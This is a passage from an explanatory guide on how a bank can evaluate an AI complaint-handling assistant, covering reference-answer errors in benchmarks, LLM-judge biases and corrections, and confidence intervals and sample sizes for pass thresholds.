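Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. In the *MisleadQA* audit, both annotators approved 149 of the 150 items and disagreed on the other, so they agreed on 99.3% of items. If the two judgments on each item are treated as coming from a first and a second annotator, chance agreement is also 99.3% and kappa is zero. The bank should therefore report the raw counts next to kappa.

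Agreement between experts doesn't prove that they are right, since two people who learned the same outdated policy will agree on the wrong deadline. BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn plain-language questions into database queries, used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, but *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) reports errors in 52.8% of a 498-question subset. For example, the reference query for a question about pupils in grades 1 to 12 also counted kindergarten.

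### How wrong reference answers change a score

If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect assistant will score about 95%. More generally, let *a* be the assistant's true accuracy, *e* the share of wrong reference answers, and *m* the chance that a wrong answer from the assistant happens to match a wrong reference. If the reference errors are spread evenly over easy and hard complaints,

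measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a) × e × m

With six categories, *m* might be about 20%. An assistant that is really 94% accurate would then score 89.4% if 5% of the reference answers were wrong, and the bank would reject it for falling below the 90% minimum.

Errors that follow a pattern can do more damage than random ones. Suppose the experts had started from the labels of the bank's old keyword software, which files everything containing the word "card" under card payments. If they had missed some of its mistakes, the test would count those mistakes as correct, and a better model would lose points for avoiding them.

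The 0.5% limit on serious errors is even more sensitive to mistakes in the reference answers. It allows five serious errors in 1,000 letters, so if the lists of forbidden content were wrong for 1% of complaints, those ten cases could decide the result. An outdated list could make scorers fail correct letters and pass false ones. The bank should have an expert recheck every letter scored as a serious error and a random sample of those scored as clean, so that corrections can lower the score as well as raise it.

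### Errors in well-known benchmarks

Northcutt and colleagues showed in 2021 that label errors were pervasive in widely used test sets and affected the ranking of models, according to Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026). In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues later found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed in MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam, and produced a corrected version called MMLU-Redux. Some mistakes are obvious. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a question that asks for a "biotic" (living) factor that could affect population growth. The answer key gives the destruction of the ozone layer, although a sudden drop in the animals' food supply was among the choices.

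Newer benchmarks don't reliably have fewer errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in its benchmark of very hard mathematics, which expert mathematicians had written and vetted (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Zhai and colleagues kept 668 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam unchanged and revised 1,143, though some of the revised questions had mistakes only in the worked solution, and these don't affect scores. In an audit of 15 Arabic test sets, *Jais 3* (2026) removed 5.3% of the 69,168 items, with the share removed from each set ranging from 0.6% to 18.2%. Land and Bikel flagged about 5% of items across seven benchmarks, but 32% in one subset.

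These percentages partly depend on what each auditor counts as an error. Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) note in *SALUS* that published estimates for BIRD range from 7% to over 50%. They checked 200 randomly chosen BIRD questions and found 68 (34%) wrong. BIRD's own team had meanwhile run an expert review, which left 47 of those 68 errors in place. A bank can't infer its own error rate from these figures, but it shouldn't assume that one round of expert review has fixed everything.

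Corrections usually raise scores and sometimes change the ranking. When Jin and Zhu corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, one system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first, and others moved by as many as nine places. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after another benchmark was revised. Corrections to Humanity's Last Exam raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points on average but did not reorder the models that Zhai and colleagues list. *From Small to Large* (2026) also found almost no change in the order of twelve models after removing 125 doubtful medical questions, although every score rose by two to three points. Some kinds of error seem to leave rankings unchanged, but any of them can affect whether a model meets a pass mark such as the bank's 90%.

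Choosing questions because models get them wrong can concentrate errors in the answer key. Question writers for Humanity's Last Exam had to show that leading models failed their questions, which is easy if the answer key is wrong. Reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if it would take "more than 5 minutes", according to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) measured the effect on a benchmark of questions about images. By its stricter standard, 13% of all questions had disputed answers, compared with 53% of the questions that every model failed. A bank that filled its test set with complaints the current model gets wrong would concentrate its own labelling mistakes in the same way.

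Those same disagreements are a good place to look for errors, though. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who ran twelve models on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The key was wrong on 63 of these, and the other six remain unresolved. But the method would have missed 51 of 85 errors that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. Land and Bikel's more elaborate statistical method also misses many. Of the items it flagged, 81% were wrong or subjective, but so were 3% of the far more numerous items it didn't flag. By those rates, the flagged group contained about 700 such items and the rest more than 500.

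The bank should therefore have experts recheck the complaints where several models agree on an answer that differs from the reference answer, along with a random sample of the others. Only the random sample can show how many errors remain. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its corrections, which came from questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong, so its overall error rate is still unknown.

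### Development set and held-out set

Before anyone tunes prompts, the bank splits its complaints into a development set and a held-out set. The project team uses the development set as often as it likes to compare prompts, adjust the document search and pick examples for the instructions. The team doesn't see the held-out set. A separate person runs the finished assistant on it, and the bank bases its decision on the results.

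Choosing the best of many attempts favours luck. Suppose the team tries 20 prompts on 200 complaints, and every prompt is really 89% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, the best prompt would score about 93% on average. Prompts for the same model share many errors, so the gain from luck is usually smaller, but it could still lift an assistant above the 90% limit. Testing on fresh complaints removes this advantage, at least until repeated use of the held-out set brings it back.

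Two letters from one customer about the same payment belong on the same side of the split, as do letters copied from the same template on a consumer website. Otherwise the team would be tuning the assistant on near-copies of complaints in the final test. Duplicates are easy to miss. *From Small to Large* found ten pairs of questions in one published medical set that were identical except for some of the answer choices. Ideally, the held-out complaints should come from the most recent months, because recent complaints are closer to what the assistant will receive after launch. Both sets need enough complaints from each category, and the held-out set should usually be larger because the approval depends on it.

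Experts may still find a wrong reference answer after the held-out test. They should correct it without knowing which model would benefit, and the bank should then rescore every model it tested.

### What to write down

Someone who joins the bank in two years should be able to work out where each test complaint came from and why its reference answer is right. The bank should therefore record the dates and channels the sample covers, the exclusions, each group's share of traffic, the weights, and the random seed, which is the starting number that lets somebody else reproduce the same draw. It should also record whether each complaint is real, altered, written by staff or synthetic, and which model and prompt produced each synthetic one.

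For the reference answers, the bank keeps the version of the instructions, both experts' original labels, the adjudicator's reasons and the policy clause behind each answer. If it overwrote the original labels with the final ones, it could not recalculate kappa or find out later that one expert had misread a rule. The bank also records which complaints are in the held-out set and who has had access to them. The International Network asks evaluators who refine their tests in stages to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The bank can use the same format for its log of prompt changes.

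Corrections also need a dated log. Epoch AI's changelog for FrontierMath gives the number of problems corrected and removed and links to the old version, so readers can tell which version a score belongs to. If the reason for a change is lost, the bank should say so. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* has thirteen corrections with no recorded reasoning, and discloses this in its notes instead of supplying an explanation later.

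## Scoring free-text answers

The categories are easy to score automatically, but the letters are not. The strictest methods use few resources and give repeatable results, but they can't account for meaning. More flexible methods can, but they make errors that the bank then has to measure.

### One letter scored five ways

Take the customer who reported a card payment she didn't make after 45 days, within the 60 that the policy allows. Suppose the payment was for $120 and went through on March 3, so she can claim until May 2. The assistant correctly files her complaint under fraud and drafts this reply:

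> I am sorry to hear about the $120 payment on March 3. You can use the disputes form in our app to report a payment you did not make. Under section 4.2 of our card terms, claims must reach us within 30 days, so this one may no longer qualify.

The letter is polite, clear and wrong.

Exact match compares an output with the reference answer character by character. It works well for the category, where "fraud" either matches or doesn't. This letter would fail, but so would a perfect letter worded differently from the reference.

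Rules check particular parts of an output. The bank might have the assistant put the claim deadline in a separate field, so that a program can add 60 days to March 3 to get the correct date, May 2, and reject the assistant's answer of April 2. Rules work well for dates, sums and links, but they catch only the errors somebody foresaw. A rule that searches for "too late" misses "may no longer qualify", and a rule against promising money could wrongly fail this letter for mentioning the $120 she lost.

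A claim check splits the letter into separate statements and checks each one against a source document. The current policy supports the statement about the disputes form and contradicts the one about 30 days. The bank should check letters against the current policy, because if the document search had supplied last year's policy and the bank used that for the check, every statement would pass. A claim check also can't detect omissions, such as the missing May 2 deadline.

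An expert using a rubric that lists the required and forbidden content for this complaint would find three faults. The letter doesn't tell the customer that she can still claim, doesn't give the date, and suggests that she is too late. It does explain how to claim, and it doesn't promise her a sum. The expert would record a serious error after about five minutes' work. This is the most trustworthy of these results, though experts also sometimes disagree.

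An LLM judge is much cheaper, but its score depends heavily on what the bank includes in the prompt. If the prompt contained only the complaint, the letter and an instruction to rate the letter from 1 to 5, the judge could easily return a 4, since nothing in the prompt would show that the limit is 60 days. Adding the current policy clause and the experts' list would give the judge the information it needs to find the error.

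Payzun and colleagues recommend scoring structured output with fixed rules, answers drawn from documents with evidence checks, and open-ended text with experts, rubrics or a controlled LLM judge.

### Building an LLM judge

An LLM judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt that explains how to score answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers and picks the better one. In direct assessment, it scores one answer on a scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it answers yes or no to each item on a list. The bank needs the yes/no format for its approval decision, because even the better of two assistants might make too many serious errors. Pairwise comparison is more useful earlier, when the team is choosing between two prompts.

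The bank's judge prompt contains the complaint, the current policy clause, the experts' list and the draft. It tells the judge to copy out the sentence that settles each item before answering, so that an expert can check the verdict in seconds. The judge may answer "cannot tell", which sends the letter to an expert. The judge's explanation is weaker evidence than the copied sentence because judges sometimes make up reasons for arbitrary scores, as Payzun and colleagues warn.

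The team adjusts this prompt on the development set and records the judge's exact version and settings. Even with these fixed, the judge's verdicts can vary between runs. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a judge with a pinned version and a temperature of 0 had a flip rate of about 2.9% when it repeated identical comparisons.

### How large the known biases are

Judges' verdicts can depend on things unrelated to quality, such as the order of the answers in a pairwise comparison. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. The winner changed with the order on 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found reversals on 55.4% of pairs with older open-weight judges.

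Other studies found much less position bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of identical answers and measured a position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) report in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that LLM judges from 2026 hardly ever change their verdicts when two answers swap places. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, and the task explains some of the rest. Zarei and colleagues forced their judges to choose between summaries of nearly equal length and quality, while Soumik's judges could declare a tie. When Zarei and colleagues added an "equal" option and had the judges assess each criterion separately, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65%.

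Verdicts that change when the two answers are shown in the opposite order are unreliable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), these verdicts matched the reference answer 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as chance, while verdicts that stayed the same matched it 60% to 69% of the time. The bank should run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts differ.

Longer answers also tend to win. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but only 57% after they held all the summaries to a fixed length. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. Some of that gain may be deserved, because a longer answer can be more complete.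 When Soumik tested padded answers, three judges preferred them, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version. The bank therefore can't apply a standard correction for length and has to test its own judge.

Formatting affected Soumik's judges more than length or position did. On pairs with the same content, four of the five judges chose the version with headings and bullet points 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average. The bank can avoid this bias by stripping the formatting before sending letters to the judge.

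The bad letter cites "section 4.2", which makes it look well founded. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges strongly penalised answers whose citations didn't match their claims, but LLM judges didn't. The LLM judges reacted to citations but didn't appear to check them. Wrong but plausible years lowered an answer's win rate by 2.7 to 9.2 points more than impossible future years did. A false citation could also raise doubts about a good answer, so Lukassen and colleagues added citations to the better answer in some tests and to the worse one in others. The bank can do the same with twenty or thirty letters.

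Finally, judges favour answers from their own model or its relatives. Each of the eight judges in Ansari and colleagues' study ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges in the main test were never given the models' names, so removing names wouldn't prevent this. The doctors' review was still incomplete, so the study doesn't show whose rankings were closer to the truth. Awuni and colleagues held answer quality fixed and measured a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of that advantage was associated with the judges' greater ability to predict text from related models.

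Precise criteria don't remove this bias. Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program could verify, such as "no commas", and looked only at answers that had failed them. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer if it was their own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria that describe something an answer should not contain were especially prone to the bias, and the bank's list of forbidden content consists of such criteria. The bank should use a judge from a different vendor than its assistant, or from a third vendor if it is comparing two. A majority vote among several judges reduced the bias in these tests but didn't eliminate it.

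### Checking the judge against experts

The bank still has to test its own judge on its own letters. Experts score a set of letters without seeing the judge's verdicts. The bank then calculates sensitivity, the share of acceptable letters that the judge passes, and specificity, the share of faulty letters that the judge fails.

Overall agreement is a poor substitute. If 995 of 1,000 letters contain no serious error, a judge that passes every letter agrees with the experts 99.5% of the time and catches nothing. Specificity can also hide a serious weakness when it combines different kinds of fault. Suppose the bank has 400 scored letters:

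| Experts' verdict | Letters | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 200 | 190 (95%) |
| Claim date missing | 100 | 95 (95%) |
| Wrong contact details | 60 | 55 (92%) |
| False statement of rights | 40 | 10 (25%) |

Sensitivity is 95%, and specificity is 160 out of 200, or 80%. But the judge missed 30 of the 40 false statements of rights, the errors the bank cares about most. The bank might be able to fix this, for example by adding a missing policy clause to the prompt, and should then test the judge again on new letters.

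Faulty letters are rare, so the bank has to collect or create them. It can use drafts from discarded prompts, or have experts put errors into good letters. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the bank should report results for the two separately.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic judge that failed in real use. The judge was supposed to flag bad conversations with an assistant that the authors' company runs to take orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the judge had caught two. In a separate batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects, none of which the judge had flagged.

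The judge had recorded many of these problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or the order confirmation. But its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the notes under brand voice. The check that decided whether a conversation passed didn't use the judge's scores. The zero is therefore mostly evidence that the form and the check were badly designed. A bank can make the same mistake if its form has no entry for false statements of rights, or if a "yes" on that entry doesn't make the letter fail.

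### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Once the bank has both rates, it can correct the judge's score. Let θ be the true share of acceptable letters, p the share that the judge passes, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. A letter can pass because it is acceptable and the judge recognises that, or because it is faulty and the judge misses the fault. Adding the two gives

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp)

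which is the same as p = θ × (Se + Sp − 1) + 1 − Sp. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

or, in words, true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges.

Suppose the judge passes 90% of letters, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The true rate is (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.75, or 93.3%. The raw score is too low because most letters are acceptable, so the judge wrongly fails more letters (5% of the acceptable ones) than it wrongly passes (20% of the faulty ones). With these error rates, the raw score is too low when the true rate is above 80% and too high when it is below.

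The 93.3% is less certain than it looks, because the bank has only estimated the judge's error rates. If the judge scored n letters, and experts had scored m₁ acceptable and m₀ faulty letters to measure its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With 5,000 judged letters and 400 expert-scored letters, 200 acceptable and 200 faulty, the 95% interval extends about 4 points either side of 93.3%. If the bank knew the judge's error rates exactly, it would extend about 1 point. Running the judge on another 50,000 letters would hardly narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 acceptable letters. Lee and colleagues' rule for allocating expert labels would assign about 327 of the 400 to acceptable letters, narrowing the interval to about 3.2 points either side, but would leave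 only 73 faulty letters for checking each kind of error.

The bank could also have experts alone score 400 random letters. That would give an interval of about 2.4 points either way, narrower than any the corrected judge gives with the same number of labels. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which using a judge is more precise than using experts alone. For a judge that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of letter, the true rate must lie between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

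The correction works worst for rare errors. The same formula can estimate the rate of serious errors if sensitivity means the share of serious errors that the judge flags. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it this way to count similar pairs among 65,704 drawn from scientific peer reviews, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. A bank's judge with those rates would flag 3.2% of letters if there were no serious errors, and 3.6% if the true rate were at the 0.5% limit. The specificity was estimated from only 94 cases, far too few to distinguish 3.2% from 3.6%. If a judge flags nothing, as in Zhang and colleagues' batch of 100 conversations, there are no flags for the correction to adjust.

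For serious errors, the judge is more useful as a screen. At those rates, it flags about 36 letters in 1,000, and experts read all of them, which takes three hours. They also read a random sample of the letters it didn't flag to estimate how many errors it missed.

The bank also can't reuse the judge's error rates from one vendor's letters when scoring another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. The formula divides by that number, so when it is low, small mistakes in the error rates cause large mistakes in the formula's result. In one comparison, reusing the rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

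### Prediction-powered inference

In prediction-powered inference, the judge scores a large set of letters, and experts score a small random sample of the same letters. The bank takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between the experts' scores and the judge's on the sample. This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge passes 90% of 5,000 letters. On a random 300 of them, the judge passes 89% and the experts pass 92%. The difference is 3 percentage points, so the estimate is 93%.

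The method saves labelling if the judge's scores follow the experts' closely, because the differences then vary less than the experts' scores do. With a mediocre judge, the plain version can be less precise than the 300 expert scores alone. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ, usually between 0 and 1:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all letters − judge's average on the sample)

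Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, the best λ here is about 0.49, which gives an estimate of 92.5%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the gain. If experts score n of N letters, and ρ is the correlation between their scores and the judge's, the result is about as precise as one from

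n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

expert scores alone. For the bank's judge, ρ² is about 0.39, so 300 expert scores do the work of roughly 470 and save about 14 hours of expert time. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and considers a judge with less than 0.2 not worth using. The serious-error judge that flagged 3.6% of letters would have a ρ² of only about 0.10, even though it catches 87% of serious errors, because its false alarms far outnumber them.

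The letters that experts score have to be a random sample. The bank can add planted errors when it measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity, as long as the judge treats them like natural ones. Planted errors would bias the result of prediction-powered inference, which assumes that the sample has the same mix of letters as the whole set.

Arawjo's paper introduces evalstats, a free software package that makes these corrections, and tests what happens without them. In simulations with scores on a five-point scale, the risk of finding a difference that didn't exist was highest when agreement between judge and humans was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". The risk fell to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a steadier judge has less random noise to mask its bias, so a small, consistent bias looks like a clear result.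 With yes/no verdicts, better agreement did reduce the risk, but one judge with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time.

Arawjo also shows the problem with real data from 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. The average score from six judges agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.66, which many researchers would accept. A standard test on the judges' scores found a difference between topics (p = 0.0002), meaning that so large a difference would be very unlikely if the topics were equal. The trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47), and neither did the judges' scores after correction with 30 human scores per topic (p = 0.31). A bank that used raw judge scores to compare fraud letters with fee letters could be misled in the same way.

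Arawjo advises correcting judge scores even when the agreement looks good, using at least 30 human scores for each group compared; evalstats does not give corrected results with fewer than 15. Perfect agreement on a small sample also calls for caution. If the judge and the experts agree on all 30 letters, the method assumes the judge makes no errors, but a judge that misses one error in every 200 letters would usually agree with the experts on all 30 too.

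## How many test cases are enough

Even with perfect reference answers and scoring, a test score depends partly on luck. If the assistant puts 470 of 500 complaints in the right category, it scores 94%. Another 500 complaints from the same year might have given 462 or 477, because some samples contain more hard complaints than others. The bank wants to know whether the assistant's true accuracy, the share it would get right across all the complaints the sample came from, is above 90%.

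### The Wilson interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range that the bank calculates from its sample by a method that works 95% of the time. If the bank drew 500 fresh complaints again and again and calculated an interval from each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. For a share of right answers, a good method is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

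(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of cases answered correctly, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.94 and n = 500, the middle of the interval is 0.9438/1.0077, or 93.7%, and the margin is 0.0212/1.0077, or 2.1 points, so the interval runs from 91.6% to 95.8%. This supports a claim of at least 90% accuracy but not of at least 93%.

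The formula gives the range of true accuracies for which a score of 470 out of 500 would be unsurprising. An assistant with a true accuracy of 90% would average 450 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 6.7, so 470 would be about three standard deviations above average. An assistant with a true accuracy of 93% would average 465, so a score of 470 would be ordinary.

The same reasoning tells the bank how many right answers it needs before the lower end of the interval clears 90%, and how often a good assistant would get that many:

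| Complaints tested | Right answers needed | Chance of passing if truly 92% accurate | Chance of passing if truly 94% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 189 (94.5%) | 12% | 46% |
| 500 | 464 (92.8%) | 29% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 919 (91.9%) | 58% | over 99% |
| 2,000 | 1,827 (91.4%) | 87% | over 99% |

An assistant whose true accuracy is 90% passes about one time in 40, whatever the sample size. Testing more complaints mainly makes a good assistant more likely to pass, since the bank counts an inconclusive result as a failure. If the bank expects accuracy of about 94%, 500 complaints are probably enough, but at 92% a test of that size would reject a satisfactory assistant seven times in ten.

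### Why the textbook formula fails on small samples

Many evaluations use a simpler formula, the Wald interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For 470 out of 500 it gives 91.9% to 96.1%, which is close to Wilson's interval. But if the assistant gets 30 out of 30 right, p(1 − p) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean that 30 complaints were enough to rule out any errors. Wilson's formula gives 88.6% to 100%.

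In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 small test sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, for models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true value. The 95% intervals based on the CLT contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions and less often with fewer. Wilson's interval stayed close to 95%.

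Arawjo ran similar simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, and the textbook formula did worse still. Arawjo also tested the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the test results themselves and uses the spread of their averages. The figures are the share of 95% intervals that contained the true rate:

| Cases | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 69% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
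| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 90% | 91% |
| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

The two studies probably differ because they simulated different pass rates. Bowyer and colleagues drew theirs evenly from 0% to 100%, while seven of Arawjo's twelve were at most 10% or at least 90%, where the textbook formula is weakest. A model that is 98% accurate gets 15 out of 15 right about 74% of the time, and the formula then gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which excludes the true rate. Vendor models that a bank would consider buying tend to have pass rates near 100%, so Arawjo's results are more relevant here.

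Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely and then updates on the results. The bank can read it as a 95% chance that the true accuracy lies inside, which is how most people mistakenly read a confidence interval. For 470 correct answers out of 500, it matches Wilson's interval to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the bank can use either.

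### Rare errors and the 3/n rule

The limit on serious errors needs more cases than the sorting limit. Suppose experts read n letters and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is q, the chance of n clean letters in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so q ≈ 3/n. A clean run of 100 letters is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, six times the bank's limit. The bank needs 598 clean letters to get the upper bound below 0.5%.

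A requirement of no errors at all is hard on good assistants. One with a true rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would produce 598 clean letters only 55% of the time. The bank can allow some errors if it reads more letters. With one error, the equation becomes

(1 − q)ⁿ + n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and the bank needs 947 letters, or roughly 950. At five minutes a letter, the options are:

| Serious errors allowed | Letters needed | Expert hours | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
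|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 50 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 947 | 79 | 76% | 44% |
| 5 | about 2,100 | 175 | 98% | 75% |

The bank has to choose a row before it starts. If it allows itself to continue from 598 letters to 947 after finding one error, an assistant exactly at the 0.5% limit has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

These numbers also apply only to a simple random sample. In the earlier example with 500 complaints about rights and 500 ordinary ones, the weighted rate of serious errors was 0.47%, just under the limit. That isn't good evidence that the assistant meets the limit, because one error among the 500 ordinary complaints is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.95% in that group, which makes up 85% of the bank's traffic.

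### A vendor's claim of one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Office of the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with the company. The office's press release called the company's accuracy metrics "likely inaccurate" but gave no error rate of its own.

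Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. It told The HIPAA Journal, in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that it had sorted hallucinations by severity under its own classification, and that the industry had no standard one. The company paid no penalty but agreed to disclose what any advertised metric means and how it calculates it, and to tell customers about its products' known limits. The settlement therefore doesn't establish the true rate.

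By the 3/n rule, supporting such a claim with an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 cases without a severe error. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but generating a summary doesn't show that it is right. Checking 300,000 summaries against patients' records at five minutes each would take one clinician 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Software could check them faster, but the errors it missed would limit how low an error rate the test could support.

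A bank that hears a similar figure from a vendor should ask who checked the outputs, how many they checked, what counted as an error, and whether the rate is per statement or per letter. If experts read 2,000 letters and found no errors, the evidence supports an error rate below 0.15%, a limit 150 times the advertised rate.

### Running the same complaint more than once

Because a vendor's model can answer the same complaint differently each time, the bank may want to run each of its 500 complaints five times. That gives 2,500 results, but they provide less information than results from 2,500 different complaints would.

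*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into two parts. Data variance comes from which questions the tester happened to pick, and prediction variance comes from the model's changing answers to the same question. Repeated runs reduce only the second. With n complaints and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

(B + V/K) / n

where B is the variance between complaints and V is the average variance within a complaint. Suppose the assistant always sorts 90% of complaints correctly and gets each of the other 10% right two times in five. Its accuracy is 94%, V is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.024, and B is 0.0324. One run of 500 complaints has a margin of about 2.1 points. Five runs bring it down to 1.7 points, about as much as adding 258 new complaints would. Even unlimited runs would be worth only about 870 complaints. A tester who treated the 2,500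 results as independent would report a margin of 0.9 points, which is far too small.

A model's total score can also stay about the same between runs while its individual answers change. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 took 18 flawed problems twice. It rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. It judged all 18 matching problems without the flaw correctly in both runs. If the bank's assistant behaves like this, a second run will show which complaints it is effectively guessing on.

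Repeat runs of the same complaint are worthwhile when they take much less work than adding a new complaint. For categories, a program can score each run with almost no work, while each new complaint needs labels from two experts, so repeats slightly improve the estimate with little extra work. For letters, an expert has to read every draft, and for a fixed number of drafts, new complaints always give at least as much information about the overall error rate as repeats do. The bank should therefore generate only one letter per complaint, unless writing the list of required and forbidden content takes much longer than scoring a draft.

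### Complaints that succeed or fail together

Different complaints can also carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose the 500 complaints are really 100 situations, each in five wordings. An assistant that misreads a situation once will probably misread its other wordings too. If each group contains m complaints and their results have a correlation of r, the set is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

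independent complaints. With m = 5 and r = 0.5, the 500 are worth 167. A score of 94% would then have an interval of 89.3% to 96.7%, and the assistant would no longer meet the 90% limit.

The usual correction, clustered standard errors, estimates this effect from the results. It takes every pair of complaints in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds the products to the variance. But it needs many groups. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small sets, the corrected intervals were still too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals. For paraphrased questions, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions, keeping each one's paraphrases together. It also cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines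 are 40% to 60% too small, which means correct margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

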